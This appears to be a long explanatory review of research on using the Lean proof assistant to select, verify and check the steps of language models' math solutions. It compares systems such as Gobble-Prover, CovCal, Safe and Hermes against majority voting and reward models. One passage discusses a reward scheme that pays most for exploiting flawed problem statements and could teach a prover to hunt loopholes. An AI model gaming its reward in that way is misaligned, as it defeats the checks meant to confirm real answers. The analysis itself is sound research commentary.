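For the hiker problem, the template would end in `2 * d / (d / 2 + d / 3) = <candidate>`, with the candidates 2.5, 2.4 and 2. The two-line proof of the right answer doesn't contain 12/5, so the program could attach it unchanged to any of the three. Lean would accept it only for 2.4. If the prover listed only 2.4, the program would not need to run Lean on the other two.

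Lin and colleagues trained two versions, one from Kimina-Prover-Distill-1.7B and the other from Pythagoras-Prover-4B. They took formal problems with one right answer, removed the answer, and added wrong ones made by altering it. The original provers attempted these problems, and the researchers kept the attempts that worked for at least one candidate. Another language model used the prover's reasoning to list the values the prover had predicted would work. The researchers then trained each prover on about 5,000 of these examples to teach it the new format.

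Reinforcement learning followed, with these rewards:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format, altered statement or forbidden command | 0 |
| Correct format, but Lean accepts no listed value | 0.1 |
| Lean accepts one listed value | 1 |
| Lean accepts two or more different listed values | 2 |

The original provers listed values in under 2% of their outputs. After training on the examples, they did so in 75–83%, and Lean accepted at least one listed value in about 21% of outputs. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to at least 98% and about 30%.

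The prover gets its highest reward for exploiting bad statements, which is odd for a prover that is supposed to find the right answer. Lin and colleagues chose this reward deliberately, to find proofs for their two-answers test. It could in principle teach the prover to look for loopholes instead of right answers, but there is little sign of this in their selection experiments, where about 1% of accepted values were wrong both before and after training.

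### How much a joint proof saves

In Lin and colleagues' selection experiments, the original provers had to divide their eight attempts per problem among the candidates, while Gobble-Prover considered all the candidates in each attempt. The table shows the share of the 630 problems for which Lean accepted a proof of the right answer.

| Solver | Kimina-Prover 1.7B, separate | Gobble-Prover 1.7B, joint | Pythagoras-Prover 4B, separate | Gobble-Prover 4B, joint |
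|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 34.6% | 40.5% | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.7% | 41.0% | 40.2% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 41.3% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.9% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 46.5% |

The joint method did best in every row, with the largest gains for the weakest solver. This makes sense because a weak solver's samples disagree more, so the separate method has to spread its attempts over more candidates. A weak solver's samples also miss the right answer more often, and only Gobble-Prover can propose an answer that isn't among them.

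The separate method used an average of 104,700 tokens per problem across the solvers and both pairs of provers (a token is a word or part of a word). The joint method reached the same accuracy with 16,400, about a sixth as many. Both counts exclude tokens from the solver and the translator. The joint method also needed only 45% of the Lean time, even though the program checked every value on the prover's list.

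Gobble-Prover also had extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of proving candidates jointly instead of separately. But that training doesn't seem to have made it a better prover in general. On miniF2F, the small version proved 70.9% of the problems within 32 attempts both before and after training, and the larger one went from 73.8% to 72.5%. So most of the saving probably comes from handling the candidates together.

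Adding candidates made little difference to how well this worked. When the list always included the right answer, the larger Gobble-Prover had a value accepted for 35.4% of statements with 6 candidates, 34.8% with 8 and 34.9% with 12.

Using the prover's own list of values also reduces the number of Lean runs. In a separate test, checking every candidate and every new proposal took 142,400 runs, and 37.8% of statements had an accepted value. Checking only the first two listed values took 19,800 runs, and the share fell only to 35.7%.

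### Proposing new answers

Lin and colleagues also tested how much it helps to let the prover propose its own answers. They gave the smaller Gobble-Prover eight candidates per statement and controlled whether the right answer was among them. The table shows the share of statements for which Lean accepted some value within five attempts.

| Candidate lists | New answers forbidden | New answers allowed |
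|---|---|---|
| Never include the right answer | 6.6% | 22.3% |
| Always include the right answer | 33.9% | 35.7% |

They conclude that new answers help most when the solver has missed the right one. This is probably true, but the table overstates the benefit because it includes false accepts. In the top left cell, every candidate was wrong and the prover couldn't add any, so all of the 6.6% must be false accepts. The 22.3% probably includes many of those same statements, and some of the new answers may be wrong. The increase in right answers is therefore probably less than the 16-point difference.

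When the prover had no candidates, Lean accepted a value for 26.1% of statements, more than when it had eight wrong candidates. A list of wrong answers can therefore be worse than no list, which is a problem for weak solvers, because their samples often don't include the right answer.

### Would more samples do as well?

A system could use the compute for translating and proving to sample more solutions and vote over them instead. None of these studies compares the two options at equal compute. Lin and colleagues compare their system with a vote over eight samples, but not with a larger vote that also uses the prover's share of the compute.

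Bourigault and colleagues limited each of their solver's solutions to 2,048 tokens. At that length, 16,400 tokens would be enough for roughly eight more solutions, and 104,700 for roughly 51. A fair comparison might therefore be a vote over 16 samples instead of 8 for Gobble-Prover, and over nearly 60 for the separate method. The true numbers depend on the size of the models and the length of their solutions, and the compute used for translation would also be enough for some extra samples.

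CovCal's main experiment comes closest to testing whether translation and checking are worth their cost. Lean-first selection was about two percentage points less accurate than a vote over the same 32 samples, so spending nothing on translation and checking would have been better. But the translator was weak, so the result doesn't show how much a good one would add for the same money.

The accuracy of a vote levels off as the number of samples grows, but a proof can still correct a common mistake like the hiker's 2.5. Lean is therefore more likely to be worth using once the vote has stopped improving.

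Eight samples may be well short of that point for a weak solver. Lin and colleagues' largest gains came with their weakest solver, so a larger vote may most easily match those gains.

Some of the checking is avoidable whichever option is better. A system that always picks its answer from the samples could run Lean only when their answers differ, because no proof can change a unanimous answer. This would not change its accuracy, and with a strong solver it would avoid running Lean on many problems.

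## Results against majority voting and reward models

Adding Lean to majority voting has changed accuracy by between about -2 and +4 percentage points. The gain reached 7 points when the prover could also propose its own answers. Weak solvers benefited most. In experiments that also included a reward model, the reward model alone improved on majority voting much more than Lean did.

Before the Lean systems, Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024) used Isabelle, another proof assistant, to choose among a language model's answers in *Don't Trust: Verify*. Yao and colleagues describe that system as similar to their own, but more dependent on prompting and built on weaker models. PROVE, a related system, filters the votes with Python programs instead of formal proofs.

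### Three experiments with a voting baseline

Three studies compare a Lean-based selector with a plain vote over the same samples. Their set-ups differ in almost every other respect:

| | FANS, first version | CovCal | Gobble-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers | Four, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Four, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters |
| Samples per problem | 8 | 32 | 8 |
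| Translator | Trained for the study | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and Goedel-Prover | Fixed list of tactics | Four small provers, up to 8 attempts per problem |
| Rule | Vote among accepted answers, with a minimum count | Most common accepted answer, unless two conflict | First accepted answer |
| Problems | MATH-500 (500), AMC 2023 (40) | MATH-500 (378) | MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024–2026 (630) |

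In all three, the system falls back on the vote when Lean doesn't settle the matter.

### Gains and losses against the vote

Yao and colleagues report relative improvements, which make small changes look large. Their abstract mentions a gain of 8.33% on AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 30.0% to 32.5%, or one more problem out of 40. A 20% gain on the same set, with a weaker solver, is also one problem (six right instead of five). The largest gain in number theory, 7.9%, is three problems out of 62.

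The table converts their MATH-500 results to numbers of problems out of 500. The second column counts the problems for which at least one of the eight samples was correct, which is the most any of these methods could get right.

| Solver | Right answer sampled | Vote | Vote with Lean | Reward model | Reward model with Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 259 | 169 | 182 | 229 | 232 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 343 | 260 | 262 | 313 | 319 |
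| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 436 | 387 | 388 | 404 | 409 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 435 | 392 | 388 | 409 | 411 |

Selecting answers with Lean got 13 more problems right than majority voting for Mistral, the weakest solver. It got two and one more right for the next two solvers, and four fewer for Qwen2-Math-7B. The paper's main results compare Lean with majority voting only for Mistral. The other comparisons are in an appendix, which describes the improvement as uniform across all four solvers despite the loss with Qwen2-Math-7B.

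The appendix also gives Mistral's majority-vote accuracy as 38.8% instead of 33.8%, which would turn the gain of 13 problems into a loss of 12. The higher figure can't be right. The appendix breaks the results down for five of the seven subjects in MATH-500, and for the total to be 38.8%, majority voting must have solved 48 of the 79 problems in the other two, geometry and counting. Only 32 of those 79 problems had a correct answer among the samples.

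Lean-first selection did worse than majority voting in Bourigault and colleagues' main run (89.1% against 91.0%). CovCal's own rule, which falls back on the vote, scored 90.5%. The 0.5-point gap between CovCal and the vote probably isn't a real loss, since CovCal almost never overrules the vote. The 90.5% averages only the 12 random splits of the data that produced a certificate, while the 91.0% averages all 20.

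The paper doesn't report the accuracy of Lean-first selection with its best translator, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, but its other figures allow a rough comparison with majority voting. Lean accepted at least one answer on about 299 problems, and the most common accepted answer was wrong on 14% of them, or about 42. The majority vote was wrong on only about 34 of all 378 problems. A system that always returned the most common accepted answer would therefore have done worse than the vote, even with this translator. The paper's default rule, which ignores Lean whenever it accepts two different answers, might avoid enough of these errors to change the result.

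Lin and colleagues found gains for every combination of solver and prover. The table shows accuracy on all 630 problems. Kimina-Prover and Pythagoras-Prover can only select among the sampled answers, while the two Gobble-Provers may also propose new ones.

| Solver | Vote | Kimina-Prover 1.7B | Pythagoras-Prover 4B | Gobble-Prover 1.7B | Gobble-Prover 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.9% | 55.6% | 56.7% | 59.8% | 59.5% |
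| Gemma-3-4B | 68.4% | 69.8% | 70.2% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 79.8% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.1% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.6% | 94.7% |

With the weakest solver, a perfect selector would get 420 of the 630 problems right. Majority voting got 333, so better selection could gain at most 87. Selecting with Lean gained 17 problems (20% of the 87) with Kimina-Prover and 24 (28%) with Pythagoras-Prover, after subtracting those that the vote got right and Lean selection got wrong.

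The Gobble-Provers gained 44 and 42 problems with the same solver, but the study doesn't separate correct selections from answers the prover itself proposed.

With this solver, Lean accepted a proof of the right answer on 37 more problems with the smaller Gobble-Prover than with Kimina-Prover, and 27 more final answers were right. With Gemma-3-4B, Lean accepted proofs of 14 more right answers, but only three more final answers were right, because the vote had already chosen most of those answers.

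### Lean and reward models

Yao and colleagues' main comparison uses a 72-billion-parameter reward model from the Qwen family. The model beat both the vote and the vote with Lean for all four solvers. It chose the right answer on 60 more problems than the vote with Mistral, 53 more with DeepSeek-Math and 17 more with each of the two Qwen solvers. These net gains are between 35% and 67% of the problems where the vote had missed a sampled right answer. Lean's best result by the same measure was 14%, with Mistral.

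The comparison favours the reward model in one way, because it has at least ten times as many parameters as any of the solvers. But smaller differences in quality between reward models don't change the order. For Mistral's samples, the two weaker reward models mentioned earlier got 212 problems right (Mistral's own) and 194 (DeepSeek's), compared with 182 for the vote with Lean. Even the reward model that transferred worst was therefore the better selector. (DeepSeek's 194 problems are 38.8%, the same as the impossible figure for Mistral's vote, so a copying error may explain that figure.)

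On MATH-500, using Lean to filter the best reward model's ranking gained three, six, five and two problems with the four solvers, whereas using it to filter the vote had caused a net loss with at least one. On AMC 2023, adding Lean to the reward model gained one problem with DeepSeek-Math and none with either Qwen solver. The reward model alone had already gained three problems over the vote there with DeepSeek-Math, four with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and eight with Qwen2-Math-7B.

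The abstract also says that the system can select all the correct solutions in fields such as number theory, but the detailed results don't support this for number theory. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B sampled a right answer to 61 of the 62 number theory problems, and the reward model with Lean selected it for 58. The claim holds for algebra with the same solver, where the system selected a right answer for all 122 problems for which the solver had sampled one. The reward model alone did so for 120.

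Most of Lean's benefit in number theory also depends on the reward model. Using Lean to filter the reward model's ranking solved three more number theory problems for DeepSeek-Math, two more for Mistral and one more for each Qwen solver. Combining Lean with majority voting solved one more for Mistral and no more for the others.

### Checking the translations first

In the abstract of the published version, Yao and colleagues report an improvement of nearly 2% across several benchmarks. That version includes the tests described earlier, in which a judge model checked the translations.

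When each solver judged the translations of its own answers, average accuracy across the benchmarks fell for three of the four solvers. With QwQ-32B as the judge, accuracy still did not improve for some combinations of solver and benchmark.

The baseline in these results is labelled only with the solver's name, so it could be the accuracy of a majority vote or of a single answer. A majority vote is much more likely. In the first version, majority voting solved 33 more MATH-500 problems than a single answer from Qwen2-Math-7B. If the later baseline were a single answer, the fallback vote alone should have produced a similar gain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the whole system solved only seven more problems than the baseline, even without false accepts.

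### How much could be chance

A benchmark is a sample of possible problems, so scores on it vary by chance. If a method's true accuracy is p, its score on n random problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 30% accuracy on 40 problems, the standard error is 7.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±14 points. At 63% on 500 problems, the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval is about ±4 points. Most of the gains from Lean are well within these ranges.

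These intervals are too wide for comparing two methods on the same samples. Problems that both methods get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between them, so only the problems that Lean corrects or spoils matter. A *sign test* treats each of these as a coin toss and calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If Lean spoils none, it must correct at least six for the result to pass the usual 5% threshold.

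A one-problem gain on AMC 2023 is therefore no evidence that Lean helps. The gains of one to five problems on MATH-500 can't pass the test, however many answers Lean corrected or made wrong. DeepSeek-Math's gain of six over the reward model passes only if Lean made no correct answers wrong. Mistral's gain of 13 over the vote passes if Lean made at most 12 correct answers wrong, which means it corrected at most 25. Yao and colleagues report only the net change, so we can't tell whether Mistral's gain passes.

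The loss in CovCal's experiment is of borderline statistical significance. Judging by the published figures, Lean-first selection corrected one wrong answer and replaced about eight correct answers with wrong ones, which would give a p-value of about 0.04 in a sign test.

Lin and colleagues' gain for their weakest solver is more secure, because their system accepted so few wrong answers. With Kimina-Prover, Lean accepted about 1,000 values across the four solvers, and at most 1.2% of them, or about 12, were wrong. Even if all 12 had replaced right answers from the weakest solver, the net gain of 17 would consist of 29 problems corrected and 12 right answers lost, which still passes the test easily. The gains of one to four problems for the strongest solver can't pass.

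Solvers, translators and provers also produce different output on each run, and the sign test doesn't account for this. Yao and colleagues give two scores for their full system with Mistral, 36.4% and 37.4%. The difference is five problems, which is as large as most of the gains they report with the other solvers. CovCal's published intervals don't capture this variation either, because all 20 splits use the same run.

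An experiment by Feng and Shi gives another indication of how small the changes can be. They built a pipeline in the style of FANS with these parts:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the solver, with eight samples per problem
- Kimina-Autoformalizer as the translator
- DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as the prover
- QwQ-32B as the judge of the translations
- a majority vote among the candidates that passed

They then replaced separate translation with BASE:

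| Benchmark | Translator calls | Problems right |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,000 → 689 | 441 → 443 |
| AMC 2022–2023 | 664 → 116 | 52 → 51 |
| AIME 2024 | 240 → 53 | 4 → 4 |

The researchers don't report a plain majority vote over the same samples, so we can't tell from the experiment whether Lean improved on it. Changing how almost every statement was written moved the score by at most two problems, so a gain of one or two problems over a vote could easily come from such a change.

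Detecting a small benefit would require much larger tests. Suppose using Lean corrects the answer on 2% of problems and introduces an error on 1%, for a true gain of one percentage point. A test would need about 2,400 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

### Room above the vote

A strong solver makes fewer mistakes for Lean to correct. The table compares the net gain from Lean with the number of problems where the right answer was among the samples but lost the vote. It includes only provers that select among the sampled answers.

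| Solver | Experiment | Problems available to gain | Net gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | FANS | 90 of 500 | 13 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | FANS | 83 of 500 | 2 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | FANS | 49 of 500 | 1 | 2% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | FANS | 43 of 500 | −4 | −9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gobble-Prover | 87 of 630 | 17 to 24 | 20–28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | CovCal | at most 34 of 378 | about −7 | negative |

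Within each study, the solvers with the most room to improve tend to gain the most. Room doesn't fully explain the gains, though, since DeepSeek-Math had nearly as much as Mistral and gained only two problems. Solvers with similar voting accuracy also had different results across studies. Majority voting was right on 78.4% of problems for Qwen2-Math-7B and 79.8% for Qwen3.5-2B, yet selecting with Lean got four fewer problems right than voting for the first and eight or nine more for the second. The sets of problems differ, so this isn't a clean comparison.

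Majority voting leaves more room for improvement on harder problems, but these are also harder to translate into Lean and prove. On the AMC and AIME problems in Bourigault and colleagues' experiment, the vote was right 40% of the time, but only 11% of the test problems had a usable accepted answer. Those answers could have raised accuracy by at most 11 points, and some of them presumably matched votes that were already right.

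### Better translators, and what they cost

Translation quality is the most likely reason the results conflict, since false accepts were far more common in CovCal's main run than in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

An experiment by Leang and colleagues shows the effect of translation errors more directly. With its usual translation judge, MAGENTA produced verified proofs for 19 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems, all with the right answer. When they removed the judge and used the first statement that type-checked, keeping the rest of the system the same, MAGENTA produced 11 proofs, five of them for wrong answers.

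Good translation may require a model much stronger than the solver, in which case one could instead ask that model for the answer. Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to translate problems for solvers as small as 0.8 billion parameters. In Leang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and 26 of the 30 from 2026 with a single answer to each. On the full set of 630 problems, it would presumably score far above the 59.8% that the weakest solver reached with its help.

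This makes Lin and colleagues' gains over voting a poor guide to whether Lean is worth adding in practice, though it doesn't undermine their main aim of comparing separate and joint proof attempts. The same problem affects Llama-3.2-3B's gain of 22 problems on MATH-500 with QwQ-32B as the judge, since QwQ-32B has about ten times as many parameters and was trained to reason. A more useful baseline would include the answer of the strongest model in the pipeline.

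CovCal's main experiment avoids the problem because the solver and the translator both have about 7 billion parameters. In that experiment, Lean did worse than majority voting. Specialised models of the same size might do better.

### Revising answers instead of selecting them

MAGENTA reached much higher accuracy than any of these selectors, but it has the solver revise its answers instead of choosing from a fixed set of samples. Leang and colleagues tested it on 93 problems from AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament:

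| Solver | Right with a single answer | Right with MAGENTA |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-7B | 69 | 93 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 79 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85 | 93 |

The smallest solver's gain of 24 problems is far too large to be chance, but some of it may come from extra attempts rather than from Lean. The baseline is a single answer, while MAGENTA can get many from the solver. On AIME 2026, K2-Horizon-7B took an average of five rounds of mathematical correction to reach a verified solution, and the 375-billion-parameter version took two. A vote over six answers from the smaller model would probably also have beaten a single answer.

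An average of five rounds is surprisingly high for a solver that gets 80% of these problems right with one answer. The average may leave out problems that needed no correction. If it doesn't, the judge must often have sent back solutions with correct answers, either because the written argument was incomplete or because the judge mistook a Lean error for a mathematical one.

One variant of MAGENTA, which made independent attempts without using Lean's error messages, is closer to a selection system. With K2-Horizon-7B, it solved 29 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems, compared with 30 for the full system. Leang and colleagues explain that the solver's first answer to the remaining problem was wrong, so no number of proof attempts could help. This is hard to reconcile with the solver alone answering only 24 of the 30 correctly. If the variant kept each first answer, unusually many of those answers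 must have been correct by chance in that run. If it also drew new answers, the experiment would amount to using Lean to choose among samples, and the improvement from 24 to 29 would be the best result of that kind on AIME problems.

The researchers also tested whether memorised answers could explain the scores. They had a model reword every AIME 2026 problem without changing the numbers or the answer. K2-Horizon-7B then solved 21 problems on its own, down from 24, while MAGENTA still solved all 30. They regard this as only partial evidence against memorisation, because a solver that had memorised the answers could still recognise a reworded problem. Changing the numbers would be a stronger test.

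## Checking the steps of a solution instead of its final answer

Lean can confirm that an answer is right even if the solution behind it is wrong. Here is a faulty solution to the hiker problem:

1. Suppose the path is 6 km long.
2. At 2 km/h, the walk up takes 2 hours.
3. At 3 km/h, the walk down takes 3 hours.
4. The whole walk is 12 km and takes 5 hours, so the average speed is 12/5 = 2.4 km/h.

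The answer is right, but steps 2 and 3 are both wrong. The walk up actually takes 3 hours and the walk down takes 2, but the mistakes cancel out when step 4 adds the times. A check of the answer still accepts 2.4, because the prover writes its own proof of the Lean statement and usually doesn't see the solution. Even if the prover receives the solution as a plan, as in MAGENTA, it can reach the answer by a different method.

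Brown and colleagues found that most, but not all, right answers to grade-school problems come from sound reasoning. Unsound reasoning behind a right answer does no harm if only the answer is needed, but it matters if a student will learn from the solution or a solver will train on it.

A step-level check gives each step its own Lean statement. This is step 2:

```lean
theorem time_up (length speed time : ℝ)
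    (h₁ : length = 6) (h₂ : speed = 2) (h₃ : time = length / speed) :
    time = 2
```

The statement is false, since 6/2 is 3, and a prover could easily disprove it.

### Safe: scoring finished solutions

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, use step checks to choose among five solutions to the same problem:

1. A language model splits each solution into steps.
2. For each step, GPT-4o reads the question and the earlier steps. It decides whether the step needs checking and, if so, writes a Lean statement for it, with up to three tries.
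3. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement.
4. The step gets one of four labels: no check needed, no valid statement, proved, or not proved.
5. A very small neural network reads the sequence of labels and gives the solution a score between 0 and 1.
6. Safe combines this score with one from a process reward model by weighted multiplication, so a very low score from either counts heavily against the solution. It returns the solution with the highest result.

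In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solver concludes that the original price was $36. Slightly shortened, the Lean statement is:

```lean
theorem original_price (sale original : ℝ)
    (h₀ : sale = 14.40) (h₁ : sale = 0.4 * original) :
    original = 36
```

The neural network is needed because a missing proof is weak evidence of a mistake. Liu and colleagues ran the pipeline on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to 500 training problems. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 had a valid Lean statement, and the prover proved 25,017 of those (81%). Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved steps.

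These figures imply that the prover succeeded on about 86% of the statements from right solutions and 76% of those from wrong ones. The rates are close partly because a wrong solution can contain many correct steps. If the prover's success on each step were independent of the others, it would prove every step in only 22% of right solutions with ten checked steps, and in 6% of wrong ones of the same length. Rejecting every solution with an unproved step would therefore discard most of the right ones.

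The researchers trained the network on about 2,000 solutions, which they had labelled by comparing the final answers with a key. The network therefore predicts whether the final answer is right. The researchers would have labelled a solution like the hiker's as correct.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with five solutions per problem. ArmoRM is an outcome reward model and Math-Shepherd a process reward model.

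| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 24.8% | 39.3% | 78.9% |
| ArmoRM | 55.1% | 32.3% | 48.6% | 79.3% |
| Math-Shepherd | 58.1% | 34.7% | 49.7% | 79.8% |
| Lean labels alone | 55.1% | 33.0% | 48.2% | 78.9% |
| ArmoRM and Math-Shepherd combined | 59.6% | 35.6% | 50.1% | 79.8% |
| Safe | 60.0% | 36.3% | 52.4% | 80.4% |
| Right answer sampled | 70.8% | 48.9% | 62.6% | 87.8% |

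The Lean labels alone beat the vote by 5 to 9 points for the three weaker solvers, which is more than most of the answer-level systems gained. But the vote was a weak baseline here, since it did worse than a single solution for Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-Math. GPT-4o, which wrote the Lean statements, solves 76.9% of these problems with one solution, far more than Safe did with any of the weaker solvers. With GPT-4o as the solver, the labels gained nothing over the vote. Some of the score's accuracy may not come from Lean, since the sequence of labels also shows how many steps a solution has.

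Safe did better than each reward model in the table used alone, but combining two ordinary reward models gave much of the same benefit. Safe beat that combination by 0.4 to 0.7 points for three of the solvers, or about two to four problems out of 500. The margin was larger only for DeepSeek-Math, at 2.3 points.

### Hermes: checking while the solver writes

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *HERMES*, run Lean while the solver is still working. Their system, Hermes, lets the solver pause after an important step and ask for a check:

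1. A translator writes a Lean statement for the step, with up to four tries. Lean type-checks it.
2. A model translates the statement back into ordinary language, and the solver judges whether it still means the same as the step.
3. A prover tries to prove the statement and its negation in parallel, with up to four attempts.
4. The solver learns whether the step was proved, disproved or neither, and then continues, revises the step or proceeds with caution.

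Hermes also stores the proved steps. When it translates a later step, it retrieves the three most similar ones and adds them to the new statement as hypotheses.

Safe selects among finished solutions, whereas Hermes can change a solution while the solver is writing it. With Hermes, if Lean disproved step 2 of the hiker solution, the solver could correct the time before using it in step 4.

Ospanov and colleagues compared Hermes with a version of Safe that used Hermes's newer translator and prover. In the table, Skywork is an outcome reward model, and the AIME 2025 columns give the number of problems solved out of 30.

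| Method | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, AIME | o3-mini, MATH-500 | o3-mini, AIME | DeepSeek-V3.2, MATH-500 | DeepSeek-V3.2, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain solution | 84.8% | 6 | 95.8% | 19 | 95.8% | 15 |
| Vote over five | 87.0% | 5 | 96.8% | 21 | 97.6% | 18 |
| Skywork, best of five | 91.0% | 9 | 96.8% | 25 | 97.4% | 16 |
| Upgraded Safe, best of five | 89.4% | 7 | 96.8% | 25 | 96.6% | 18 |
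| One Hermes solution | 91.2% | 9 | 97.2% | 26 | 98.4% | 21 |
| Vote over five Hermes solutions | 93.0% | 10 | 97.0% | 26 | 98.6% | 23 |

The abstract's "up to 40%" improvement on AIME is relative and refers to DeepSeek-V3.2 solving 21 problems instead of 15. A single Hermes solution did at least as well as every method that chose among five plain ones. Many of the margins are small. With o3-mini, for example, Hermes solved one more AIME problem than Skywork. Hermes also scored 2.5 to 2.9 points above the vote for all three solvers on CollegeMath, a set of college-level problems.

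The upgraded Safe had less success with strong solvers. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it solved about five fewer MATH-500 problems than the vote.

In Safe's experiments, a strong translator may have helped weak solvers. This is less likely to explain Hermes's results, because its translator and prover have only 8 billion parameters each, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3.2. But each problem had a limit of 8,192 tokens, which is tight for models that reason at length and may have cut off some of the plain solutions.

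An experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 suggests that the proofs themselves contribute to accuracy. When Ospanov and colleagues replaced the prover model with Lean's built-in tactics, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.4% to 93.0%, and the number of AIME problems answered correctly fell from 20 to 15. Removing the store of proved steps reduced the number of correct answers by only two on each benchmark, which could be due to chance.

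The number of translation attempts mattered even more. On HARDMath2, a harder set, Hermes scored 16.6% with one translation attempt per step and 30.3% with four, using four proof attempts in both cases. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 25.6% on the same set without Lean. If V3.1 would score similarly without Lean, trying to check steps and often failing may be worse than not checking them at all.

### Can a translator preserve a mistake?

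Checking a step in Lean is useful only if a wrong step is translated into a false statement. FaithformBench, the source of the terms "error induction" and "silent correction" used earlier, tests whether this happens.

Its creators started with 1,179 solutions to problems from grade school to olympiad level, all of which human experts had found free of errors. They split these solutions into 12,784 steps that make a checkable claim, leaving out definitions such as "let x = 5". GPT-5.2 then wrote a subtly wrong version of each step. According to three language-model judges, 97.8% of the altered steps were wrong, and human reviewers agreed with one of the judges on 95.9% of a sample of 219.

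Eight translators turned the original and altered versions of each step into Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then tried to prove each statement and its negation, with two attempts. If Lean accepts a proof of an altered step's statement, the translator must have lost the mistake. If it accepts a disproof of an original step's statement, the translator must have introduced one. Neither conclusion requires a judge to compare the Lean code with the text, but both depend on the steps being correctly labelled as right or wrong.

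The translators lost mistakes in several ways:

| Altered step | Translator | What the Lean statement claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | StepFun-Formalizer | The right product, 108 |
| A line segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | GPT-5.2 | 12 = 12 |
| If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (it is 45) | Kimina-Autoformalizer | The same, but for natural numbers x, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5 |
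| Change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 | If change = paid + cost, then change = paid + cost |

Among the four specialised translators, the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Formalizer translated correct steps best. It was also the only one to produce a valid statement for more than 90% of steps on each of the three harder datasets. But on those datasets it also had the highest rate of altered steps with an accepted proof. The benchmark's creators suggest that this is because training translators to produce correct Lean may also teach them to repair what they translate.

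The four general-purpose models kept more of the mistakes in their translations. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had better overall scores than Goedel-Formalizer on every dataset. The prompt for the general-purpose models told them not to correct errors and included an example of a false sum translated as written, which may explain part of the difference.

A second test altered the steps with simple rules, such as changing a number or swapping an operator. On the three harder datasets, the share of Goedel-Formalizer's altered steps that Lean proved rose by another 9 to 11 percentage points. The researchers think these cruder mistakes were easier for the model to detect and correct. Some of the rise may instead have occurred because the rules sometimes produce a true step, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd".

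*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) found a similar weakness in seven models that translate whole proofs into Lean. When the researchers changed a value, symbol or step, the models mostly failed to translate the change faithfully.

Hermes uses a translator from the Goedel family, so this problem could affect it. Its back-translation should catch a case like 108 in place of 118 if the solver detects the difference. In a manual audit, Ospanov and colleagues found that 86% of step translations were faithful on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME. Solutions to harder problems have more steps, and DeepSeek-V3.2 made an average of 5.5 check requests per MATH-500 problem and 10.4 per AIME problem. If translation errors were independent, every checked step in a solution would have a faithful translation about 44% of the time on MATH-500 and 10% on AIME.

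### What each kind of check can catch

The table assumes faithful translations and a prover strong enough to settle the statements.

| Mistake in the solution | Checking the answer | Checking the steps |
|---|---|---|
| An arithmetic slip that changes the answer | Catches it | Catches it and shows where it is |
| Mistakes that cancel out | Misses them | Catches them |
| A misreading of the problem | Catches it | Catches it only at the step that misreads the problem |
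| A missing case | Catches it | Often misses it |

The misreading is hard to catch because each step is checked on the assumption that the earlier steps it uses are correct. Suppose the solver reads "60% off" as "60% of the original price". It would write `sale = 0.6 * original` and conclude that the shirt originally cost $24. That conclusion follows from the equation, so Lean would accept a proof of it. To find the mistake, the system has to compare the equation with the wording of the problem.

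Leaving out context causes the opposite error. One correct step in FaithformBench is that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3, where a, b and c are the three roots of x³ + 3x − 1. The Herald translator kept only the condition abc = 1. The numbers 1, −1 and −1 satisfy that condition, but their cubes add up to −1, so Lean accepted a disproof of a correct step. Hermes stores steps to supply missing context, but a mistranslated one could add a misleading hypothesis to later statements.

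Checking each step may not reveal a missing case. For the earlier equation with the solutions 3, 5 and 7, a solver might substitute 3 and 7, find that both work, and conclude that the solutions are 3 and 7. Lean can prove both substitutions, but the conclusion looks like a summary, and Safe's translator may label summaries as needing no check. Lean could not prove an answer-level statement that the solution set equals {3, 7}, because that statement is false.

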